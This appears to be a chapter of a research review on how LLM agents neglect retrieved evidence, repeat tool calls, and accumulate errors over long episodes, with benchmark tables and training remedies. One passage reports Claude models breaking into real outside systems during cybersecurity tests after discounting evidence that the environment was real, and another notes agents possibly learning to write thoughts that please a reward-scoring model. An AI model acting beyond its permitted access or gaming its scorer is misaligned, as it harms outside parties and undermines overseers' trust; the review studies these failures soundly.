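To limit how much models could rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their scores on the original BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. So agents search much less well when they can't guess what they are looking for, but the scores don't separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it.

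### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies tested GLM 5.1 with the same document collection. It was the best agent in Liu and Zhu's study, answering 74.1% of the questions correctly, but in *LiveBrowseComp* it used supporting evidence less often than any other model. These results are compatible because the studies count different things. An agent might find supporting documents in six searches, mention what it found in two of those searches within three rounds, and answer correctly. Its rate of use would be 33%, but it would have no utilization gap, because Liu and Zhu classify only failures. An agent could also discuss every document it found and still draw the wrong conclusion. The rate of use may also be low because several documents support the same fact, or because the agent returned to the evidence after more than three rounds.

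In all the studies, agents rarely succeed without the right documents. Liu and Zhu found a score of 2.2% for agents without a gold document, which is close to the lowest scores in the test without supporting documents.

They differ on whether it is a problem for agents to search from their own guesses. One of Liu and Zhu's questions asks for the bird of a US state, with clues such as the height of its capitol building and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. Kimi K2.6 guessed one state after another, dropped those that the search results ruled out, and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to allow a foreign answer and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away every clue that did not fit and reported the Himalayan monal. The share of model-originated queries is therefore a poor measure of neglect unless one also knows whether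 the agent gave up guesses that the evidence contradicted.

### Judging each thought

An agent can also ignore its retrieved results and answer correctly from memory, so checking only the final answer can miss the neglect. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore judged individual steps. Experts annotated 190 trajectories for the paper's benchmark, SeekBench, and a language model then labelled 28,493 more. All the agents, including Search-R1 and three others trained by reinforcement learning, used 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by now.

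SeekBench measures an agent's groundedness, recovery and calibration. Groundedness is the share of reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports. Recovery is how soon an agent gets from poor evidence to good evidence. Agents recovered fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result. Calibration is whether the agent answers when its evidence is good and keeps searching when it is not.

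Groundedness was low for every agent. The untrained model with a few examples in its prompt scored highest, at 0.27, so reinforcement learning had not made the reasoning better supported. When Search-R1 summarised what it had found, 63% of its steps had support, but no agent reached 20% when it planned its next search. Plans presumably score badly in part because they contain few facts for a document to support. A plan such as "I should look for the director next" can still be a good response to a search result.

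For calibration, Shao and colleagues give each turn an evidence state E. It is 2 if the evidence is both clear and sufficient, 1 if only one of these holds and 0 if neither does. The ideal agent answers if and only if E = 2. The calibration error of a trajectory is

CE = Σₖ P(E = k) · |P(answer | E = k) − π*(k)|

where π*(2) = 1 and π*(0) = π*(1) = 0.

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence (%) | Had good evidence but gave no answer (%) | Calibration error |
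|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1 | 3.0 | 0.329 |
| With examples in the prompt | 51.1 | 2.4 | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 8.5 | 0.309 |

Training clearly made the agents more willing to wait for evidence, but the calibration error hardly moved because its formula treats an unsupported answer and one extra check as equally bad. Suppose one agent has poor evidence for four turns and answers on the fourth. It should have waited on all four turns but answered on one of them, so its error is 0.25. Another agent has poor evidence for two turns, then good evidence for two, and answers on the last. It answered on only half of its good turns, which were half of all its turns, so its error is also 0.25. The first column of the table is therefore the better guide.

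### Why rewarding only the answer is not enough

Search-R1's training suggests why an agent's thoughts may drift away from the evidence. The reward depends only on the final answer, so two trajectories that reach the correct answer get the same reward, even if the agent reasoned carefully from the documents in one and ignored them in the other. Training makes both more probable. Ignoring documents lowers the reward only when it leads to a wrong answer, which it often doesn't if the model already knows the answer or finds it in a later search.

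Zhou and colleagues checked three links in each trajectory: whether the query follows from the thought before it, whether the thought after a search makes proper use of the results, and whether the last thought supports the answer. On HotpotQA, a judge model found that 81.7% of Search-R1's queries followed from the preceding thought, but only 56.4% of the thoughts after a search made proper use of the results. Search-R1 was thus much better at acting on its thoughts than at basing them on search results. Its high rate for queries fits the low rates of thought-action mismatch in poker and coding.

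An agent's final score is a poor measure of how it reasons about search results. A variant of Search-R1 with an additional reward for correct formatting answered 48.8% of a set of everyday factual questions correctly, slightly more than the original's 48.0%. But the judge accepted only 24.1% of the variant's thoughts about search results, compared with 68.5% for the original. The variant often restated the question and searched again without discussing the documents.

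Zhou and colleagues then added a small reward for thoughts that use the results. The reward was

R = 1.0 · R(answer) + 0.05 · R(use of results)

in the version that performed best. A separate 14-billion-parameter model judged the thoughts. It had learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

| Benchmark | Thoughts that use the results, before (%) | After (%) | Correct answers, before (%) | After (%) |
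|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 76.2 | 93.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| TriviaQA | 74.5 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| PopQA | 69.5 | 81.9 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| HotpotQA | 61.4 | 71.8 | 43.7 | 44.5 |
| 2Wiki | 34.9 | 35.4 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| MuSiQue | 44.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| Bamboogle | 65.1 | 74.4 | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| Average | 60.8 | 69.7 | 43.1 | 44.7 |

The reward improved the thoughts without lowering accuracy. However, the model that scored the thoughts in this table also awarded the reward during training, so some of the improvement may consist of learning to write thoughts that this model scores highly.

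Zhou and colleagues also argue that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but the results in their table do not support this. Accuracy rose most on 2Wiki, where the use of results barely changed, and least on NQ, where it changed most. When they applied the new reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, the share of thoughts that used the results rose further, to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. There is a good case for using such a reward to get reasoning that people can check against the sources, but little evidence so far that it leads to more correct answers.

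### Actions that need evidence first

Neglect matters more when the agent changes something in the world. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark of 656 cases, including refunds, software operations and healthcare records, in which an agent has to establish certain facts before it acts. An action a is supported if the agent has established every fact in a list R(a) beforehand:

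Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

The evidence has to be about the object the agent acts on. If a customer disputes charge C2, reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are equal. An agent that refunds the right amount by luck, without checking, still fails. A program scores each trajectory against these rules without using the agent's reasoning. People audited 300 of the program's decisions on whether an action had support and overruled five.

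| Task | Cases | Success of ten model and harness combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action as allowed, blocked or deferred | 86 | 77.9 to 97.7 |
| Investigate, then correctly do nothing | 175 | 34.3 to 72.6 |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3 to 61.1 |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 12.1 to 65.2 |
| Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 34.1 to 65.9 |

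The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in two harnesses. They judged proposed actions well but often failed when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. Three of the model-harness combinations did both tasks on the same 100 cases, so differences between cases don't explain the gap. They judged 95% to 99% of the cases correctly when given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% on their own.

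In most of these failures, the agents acted before gathering all the evidence, rather than neglecting evidence they already had. In the tasks with one action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the agents' first attempts to act came before they had finished the required investigation. When they finished it first, nine of the ten combinations completed the task 93% to 100% of the time, and the tenth did so 83% of the time.

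The harness affected how the agents failed. With GLM-5.2, switching harnesses cut premature actions from 66% to 29% of the single-action cases but raised cases in which the agent never acted from 1% to 37%. The success rate stayed about the same.

### Removing the decisive record

To test whether the evidence influenced the decision to act, Lin and colleagues changed the evidence in 43 of the single-action cases and kept the task the same. In one version, they made a decisive record unavailable. In another, which was possible for 22 of the cases, they altered a field so that it ruled out the action. They ran both versions with three of the combinations.

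A contradictory field lowered the probability of acting by 55 to 70 percentage points, and a missing record lowered it by 37 to 45 points. But with the record missing, the agents still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of those 66 episodes, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record. If it made that call before acting, it proceeded as if the response contained the decisive fact when it did not, which is evidence neglect. The count does not establish the order of the two calls, so some of the agents may have acted first and called that tool afterwards.

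The researchers then kept the record missing and varied what else the agent read.

| What the agent received | DeepSeek: acted, out of 43 | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The relevant tool responses, collected in one package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| A claim by the requester that someone had checked the record and found it satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Collecting the responses in a package meant the agents didn't have to find them, but they still acted in 30% to 42% of the cases, and only Qwen's improvement was clearly larger than chance. So failure to look can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the requester's claim is surprising, because one would expect an assurance that everything is in order to encourage action. Perhaps the claim drew attention to a record whose absence the agents would otherwise have overlooked, or perhaps they distrusted a claim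 they could not confirm. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three agents. Adding irrelevant records to the package made the agents look up about one more item per case but did not clearly change how often they acted.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

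## Repeating calls that return nothing new

An agent can also disregard a tool result by requesting it again. Yao and colleagues noticed this in some of ReAct's failed runs but did not count the cases. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines these loops in a way that a program can check, measures how often they occur and compares ways of stopping them.

The main benchmark was CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that take many small tool calls. In one task, the agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned that same position. The agent later repeated the search twice without first marking the server, so both calls could only return the same position again. It marked the server later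 in the run.

### The rule and some hard cases

Let aₜ be the call at step t and oₜ the observation that comes back. The signature of the step is

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The two observations have to match character for character. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

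Like other exact-match rules, this one doesn't account for why the agent repeated a call, and it misses reworded searches that return the same pages. Suppose an agent checks three times whether a software build has finished and gets "running" each time. The second and third checks count as repeats, even though the agent is only waiting and learns each time that the build is still running. If the tool also prints the elapsed seconds, the observations differ and none of the checks count as repeats. A retry after a network fault counts as a repeat if it returns the same error but not if it succeeds, although the agent made the same decision in either case.

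Other researchers use looser rules. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by national AI safety institutes, counts three or more identical calls in a row, whatever they return. *CARE-PO* (2026) treats a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the Jaccard similarity between the two calls is at least 0.8 for their arguments and 0.9 for their results. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both.

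| Situation | Chen and colleagues | Seah and colleagues | *CARE-PO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks on a build, all "running" | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| The same checks, with elapsed seconds in the reply | No | Repeat | Depends on the length of the reply |
| One retry after a network fault, same error | Repeat | No | Repeat |
| Reworded search, same pages | No | No | Only if the wording is close enough |
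| Tests run again after an edit, same failure | Repeat | No | Repeat |
| Two calls in alternation, same results each time | Repeat | No | Repeat |

None of the three rules handles every case well. Even the near-duplicate rule misses a search for "kettle return policy" followed by one for "return policy kettles". If each word is one token, the queries share two of four different words and score only 0.5.

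Chen and colleagues also tried a broader category of calls, which use the same tool as an earlier call with different arguments and either return the same text or differ only slightly from the earlier call. With the full history in the context, Qwen3-8B made such calls more often in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed, so many were probably ordinary exploration. This is a good reason to prefer the strict rule, even though that rule misses some wasted calls.

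Seah and colleagues applied their rule to two unnamed models working on cybersecurity puzzles and found repetition in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of the other's. In one of their examples, an agent types "HEAD NORTH" into a program three times. If that command moves a player through a game, the agent may have been making progress, but a reader would need to see the program's replies to tell.

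They also looked for stagnant reasoning, defined as a Jaccard similarity above 75% between successive thoughts. It appeared in 3.6% of the first model's runs and 55.3% of the second's. These figures are not comparable with loop rates, because an agent that opens fifty files one after another may write nearly the same thought before each one, and an agent in a loop may word each thought differently.

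*CANDID* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, uses a fixed rule to detect repetitive patterns. When the rule fires, the model uses the current screen and recent steps to assess whether the agent is still making progress. This could in principle let an agent wait for a build to finish, and it requires an extra model call only when the rule fires.

Some endless runs come from the harness rather than the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles of model or tool calls without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model requests web searches. Those searches could all be different, so the run may not contain a loop in the sense used here. The remedy is a limit in the code.

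### Loops after the harness shortens the history

Long episodes often require context compression, in which the harness replaces part of the history with something shorter. In Chen and colleagues' standard setting, this happened whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model summarised the rest.

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. When summarising began at 2,048 tokens, the rate was 64.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and 61.9% with summaries on the 139 tasks that were long enough to trigger compression. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, with rates of 44.0% with its full history and 43.7% with summaries.

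To find out why, the researchers took 300 histories from just after a compression and removed the record of the latest completed call from a copy of each. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

The researchers also rebuilt the context in several ways at 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, to test what the agent takes from the record.

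| What the context contains | Samples that make the call (%) |
|---|---|
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7 |
| The same, plus a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9 |
| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0 |
| The full history, with the record of the call | 16.5 |
| The full history, without that record | 53.3 |

Knowing a call's result made the agent much less likely to repeat it, but having planned the call had no effect. The researchers also looked at 80 points where the same call had earlier returned something different, so retrying was reasonable. At these points, knowing the result lowered the repeat rate only from 64.8% to 51.7%. The agent can therefore tell a pointless repeat from a sensible retry to some extent.

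Missing records are still only part of the cause, since the agent with the full history looped in 29.0% of runs. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. Compression thus seems to have added loops that repeat replaced calls, while other loops remained about as frequent.

Small risks at each step may explain many of the remaining repeats. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each of eleven steps, about 31% of its runs would contain a repeat. The comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call, but it shows that a record can work well at each step and still fail to keep a whole run free of loops.

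Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a related effect in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. At each of 590 compression points, they restored the same state and let MiniMax-M3 continue for up to five actions, either from the summary or from the history the summary was about to replace. When the agent continued from the summary, the environment rejected its first action more often, by 0.108 per run. Repeats of earlier calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action but by more at the second. Perhaps the agent first acts on wrong information about its current situation and then looks up the information again.

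Lost facts can't be the only problem in AppWorld, because the agent can retrieve them from the apps. Deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, except under the tightest limit. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that an intact record of the latest steps helps the agent keep track of its progress. On CodeGym, however, Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 65.3% with old messages deleted, which was worse than with summaries, so the result may depend on the model or the task. A later study of AppWorld, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), found that most compressions caused only some extra work and that a small number did the severe damage.

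### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues found this for all six models they compared, each with compression.

| Model | Runs with a loop that failed (%) | Runs without a loop that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 |
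| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 |

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* likewise reports that repeated actions in RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover correlate strongly with failure. But a hard task could cause both, because it takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself, and the agent is more likely to fail at it. An agent that has run out of approaches to try may also start repeating calls after it can no longer complete the task.

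Preventing repeated calls is a better test of whether they affect success. A blocker that refused to run any call Qwen3-8B had already made cut the share of runs with an executed loop from 57.3% to 5.7%, but success barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. When the researchers instead sampled outputs more randomly, the loop rate rose to 63.3% and success to 29.3%, though a four-point difference in success on 300 tasks could be chance. The higher loop rate is also evidence against the early suspicion that loops come from always choosing the most probable token, at least for this model.

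Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, found a much larger effect with Jev, a fast model that scores the permitted actions and picks one without writing any reasoning. In MapReader, a text game about navigation, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it did not get stuck repeating itself and only 3 of the other 64. When the harness replaced each repeated action with Jev's next choice, success rose from 39% to 62%, so Jev was evidently capable of solving some of the tasks in which it had been stuck.

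Stopping a repeated call helps only if a useful action replaces it, which may explain the results of the two interventions. The blocker gave Qwen3-8B the old result with a warning and left the model to generate a different action, while Jev's harness supplied one.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, offer more indirect evidence from a simulated mechanical puzzle. They define a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial, and loops correlated with lower success (r = −0.69). When they misreported the outcomes of GPT-4o's actions 40% of the time, it repeated itself less and solved about 66% of the puzzles, up from 23% with accurate reports. The false reports may have interrupted the agent's repetition, but they also changed its other inferences about the puzzle, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of loops.

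### Breaking a loop from outside

Chen and colleagues compared remedies for Qwen3-8B on the same 300 tasks, all with summaries except in the last row.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Block duplicate calls | 5.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Reflect when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Add a ledger of past calls to the summary | 62.7 | 23.3 | 15.5 |
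| Use a better compressor (ACON) | 46.3 | 29.3 | 14.8 |
| Penalise repeats in reinforcement learning | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| Train on the agent's own recoveries | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| The same training, plus the blocker | 1.3 | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| None, but with the full history | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.2 |

The table overstates the blocker's benefit. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it used as many tokens as before. A blocker that returns the old result can also do harm by hiding a change. Without a blocker, about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, as when an agent checks something it has just changed.

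In reflection, the model criticises its own conduct before acting, in this case whenever a detector finds it stuck. Reflection and a plain reminder both made almost no difference, and 58.7% of runs looped after the reminder.

Better summaries helped somewhat. ACON, which improves its instructions by comparing runs that succeeded with the full history to runs that failed without it, lowered the loop rate by 11 points. But the loop rate was still between 52.0% and 62.7% with three kinds of summary that included an explicit record of past calls. Min and colleagues rewrote the summarising prompt to favour summaries that led to fewer rejected and repeated calls in the next few steps. On AppWorld, this beat existing methods in success and reliability, and the agent needed nearly as few steps as with the full history.

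Yu and colleagues use a loop as a signal to bring in a stronger reasoning model. Their harness counts how often Jev has taken each action in the same observed state. When Jev proposes an action for the third time in that state, the stronger model takes over for two actions. In one household task, Jev had put a tomato in the microwave without cooling it first, and then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The stronger model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six steps later. Without the stronger model, Jev had reached the 100-step limit on this task.

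| Environment | Jev alone (% solved) | Next choice instead of a repeat | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes over briefly | DeepSeek throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6 | 88.8 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| MapReader | 39.0 | 62.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Cooking game | 54.0 | 66.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 |

The timing of the help seems to matter as well as the amount. Success on MapReader was 99% when loops triggered a takeover by another strong model, GLM-5.3, but 74% when it took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions. Part of the gap may be because each random takeover lasted one action instead of two.

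Detecting a loop comes too late if the agent has already done something it can't undo. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 cooking games when it played alone but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. In each of the 17 lost games, Jev had made an irreversible mistake, such as ruining an ingredient.

### Training on the agent's own recoveries

Chen and colleagues turn the loops themselves into training data. Their method builds each example as follows:

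1. Let the agent attempt training tasks with compression switched on.
2. Find a repeat with the rule above. This call is the rejected action y⁻.
3. Look further along the same run for the first action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. This is the chosen action y⁺.
4. Pair both with x, the context just before the repeat. If the agent never recovers, discard the case.

In the server task, y⁻ is the third search and y⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. Building these pairs doesn't require a correct answer or a label for whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

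The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model π relative to a frozen copy π₀ of its original version by minimising

L = −log σ(β · [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here β controls how strongly a given change affects the loss, and the researchers set it to 0.05. The loss falls when the chosen action gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both actions in the pair matter. Imitating only the chosen actions left the loop rate at 37.7%, and pairing each repeat with a chosen action from some other pair left it at 36.1%.

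Since y⁺ comes from a later moment in the run, it may not be the right move at x. This seems to do little harm, because the model mainly learns to avoid the repeat. At 250 loop points from tasks outside the training data, training reduced the rate of repeated calls from 15.6% to 6.0%. The model took the recorded recovery about as often as before (19.2% and 20.8%), but it ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

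Ending early helps explain why the success rate on Qwen3-8B barely rose. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average and solved 30.1% of its attempts. The untrained agent also solved 30.1% on these tasks but took 13 steps. Training removed wasted steps there without producing more correct answers.

Larger models gained more from the same method. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, recovering most of what it had lost to compression. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3%. Stronger models are presumably better at choosing a useful next step once they stop repeating themselves.

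A low loop rate is therefore not enough to show that an agent has improved. Chen and colleagues make this precise. Let W be the number of working calls an agent makes after the first compression, and suppose each has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, then

E[W] ≤ ε / δ

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the agent can make at most 2.5 such calls on average. It has to either get better at recognising repeats, which lowers δ, or take fewer steps. In one variant with a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

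The standard version got better at recognising repeats. In runs that reached steps 5 to 9, the share of those steps that were repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Adding pairs from other kinds of task also reduced loops in web research. On BrowseComp-Plus, the share of runs that looped fell from 22.4% to 1.2%, and accuracy stayed the same. But in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, 83.5% of runs still looped, and success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

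### Reinforcement learning that makes reasoning repetitive

Training can also create repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on multi-step tasks. In a gambling task, the models at first reasoned about the options in varied ways. Later they wrote much the same text each time, and their performance eventually collapsed. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. They argue that training reinforces whatever wording happened to earn a reward, and the model then learns from its own increasingly uniform output.

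In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at training step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the starting positions where repeated attempts earned the most varied rewards. Keeping three quarters of the attempts delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it.

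The follow-up describes a form of repetition that is harder to notice. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, start from an identity in information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Z is the reasoning and X is the context it responds to. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety when the context stays the same, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the context. Developers usually monitor H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero, a failure called template collapse. For example, a model might switch between ten wordings of "push the box towards the target" whatever the puzzle looks like.

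To detect when reasoning has stopped responding to its context, researchers compute how probable the model finds a piece of reasoning under each of many contexts, including its own. If the reasoning responds to its own context, that context should usually give the highest probability. After a complete collapse, this would happen only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 contexts. Across training runs, a measure of this kind correlated with final performance at +0.39, while measures of variety correlated with it at −0.11 to −0.14.

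One proposed explanation is that training combines two pressures. Differences in reward between attempts at the same task push the model towards reasoning that works for that task. Other terms in the training objective, which act the same way on every task, keep the model close to its earlier version and its output varied. When all attempts earn about the same reward, only the second pressure remains. Dropping tasks with little difference in reward from each update raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and its average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%.

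Neither study counted repeated tool calls, and a model that reuses its phrasing across episodes may not loop within any one of them. A connection is still plausible, because reasoning that hardly depends on the context can't reflect what the last call returned. Du, Xue and colleagues report something closer to a loop in *Escaping the Echo Trap*, which studies models that learn to reflect on their own answers over several turns. The models copied their earlier reflections to keep earning the reward and then stopped trying new strategies. The researchers attribute this to training that does not identify which parts of an attempt earned the reward.

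## Why errors become more likely as an episode gets longer

Agents fail more often in long episodes than in short ones, partly because each extra step is another chance to make an error. The chance of an error at each step can also rise during an episode, so an agent's accuracy over its first ten steps may be a poor guide to its accuracy at the hundredth.

### Compounding at a constant error rate

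The arithmetic rests on three premises:

1. The agent gets every step right with the same probability p.
2. Errors are independent, so how the agent did on one step has no bearing on the next.
3. The agent never recovers, so a single error makes the whole task fail.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023, in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If they hold, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself n times:

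P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length at which the success rate falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms. This gives n · ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. That chance falls to about 50% after 69 steps when p = 0.99, and after 693 steps when p = 0.999.

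*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 0.990 to 0.991 lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 77, but raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 lengthens it from 346 to 693. A single-step benchmark would show the same small gain in both cases, so a reader might think progress had stalled.

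Suppose the error rate rises evenly from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, instead of staying at 1%. The agent then completes all 100 steps without an error about 13% of the time, down from 37%. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without an error, falls from 69 to 47.

Relaxing the second premise can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent now completes 57% of 100-step tasks. So when researchers pool easy and hard tasks, success can fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts, even if the agent becomes less accurate during every hard task.

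### An easy task made long

Testing whether the error rate rises over an episode requires a task whose later steps are no harder than its first. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) in the first turn, the correct total is 57. If the user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

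The model gets its plan from the user's words and all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary, so any mistake is one of execution, meaning carrying out steps already chosen. The model calls no tools, so this is not a full agent task, but like agent tasks, it requires the model to keep a state up to date over many steps.

A single wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model adds correctly from then on. To separate new mistakes from old ones, turn accuracy counts a reply as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Task accuracy counts only runs with no mistakes so far.

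The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its turn accuracy had been constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% or less to produce this result, well below its accuracy at the start. Turn accuracy instead declined during the runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

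The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster when they had to look up the number first. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

How the steps are divided into turns also matters. For the same number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when the additions were spread over many short turns. Gemma3 12B did well with very short or very long turns and badly with medium ones.

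### Histories with planted errors

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. In an ordinary run, context length and the number of mistakes increase together. Sinha and colleagues separated their effects by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, setting the share that were wrong, and measuring turn accuracy at turn 100.

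A model can do worse later in an episode because its context is longer or because the context contains its own earlier errors, an effect called self-conditioning. If the model does worse than on the first turn even when all its earlier replies are correct, the cause must be length. Self-conditioning must be the cause if accuracy falls as the share of wrong replies rises while the length stays the same.

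The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless history, and less accurate still with errors in it. Three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was flawless. Greater size had therefore largely overcome the effect of length, at least up to that point. But the larger models' accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

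Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way models learn. Models learn largely by predicting the most probable continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate. This would explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing patterns, but the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

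Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model would make by itself. Most models would get far fewer than half of the sums wrong in an easy task, so an experiment that uses a half-wrong history gives clearer evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in ordinary use.

### Why thinking models were unaffected

When set to think at length before answering, the Qwen3 models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

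The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its context. Or the cause may be that the setup removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model reasoned from scratch on each turn. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found no references to its earlier answers.

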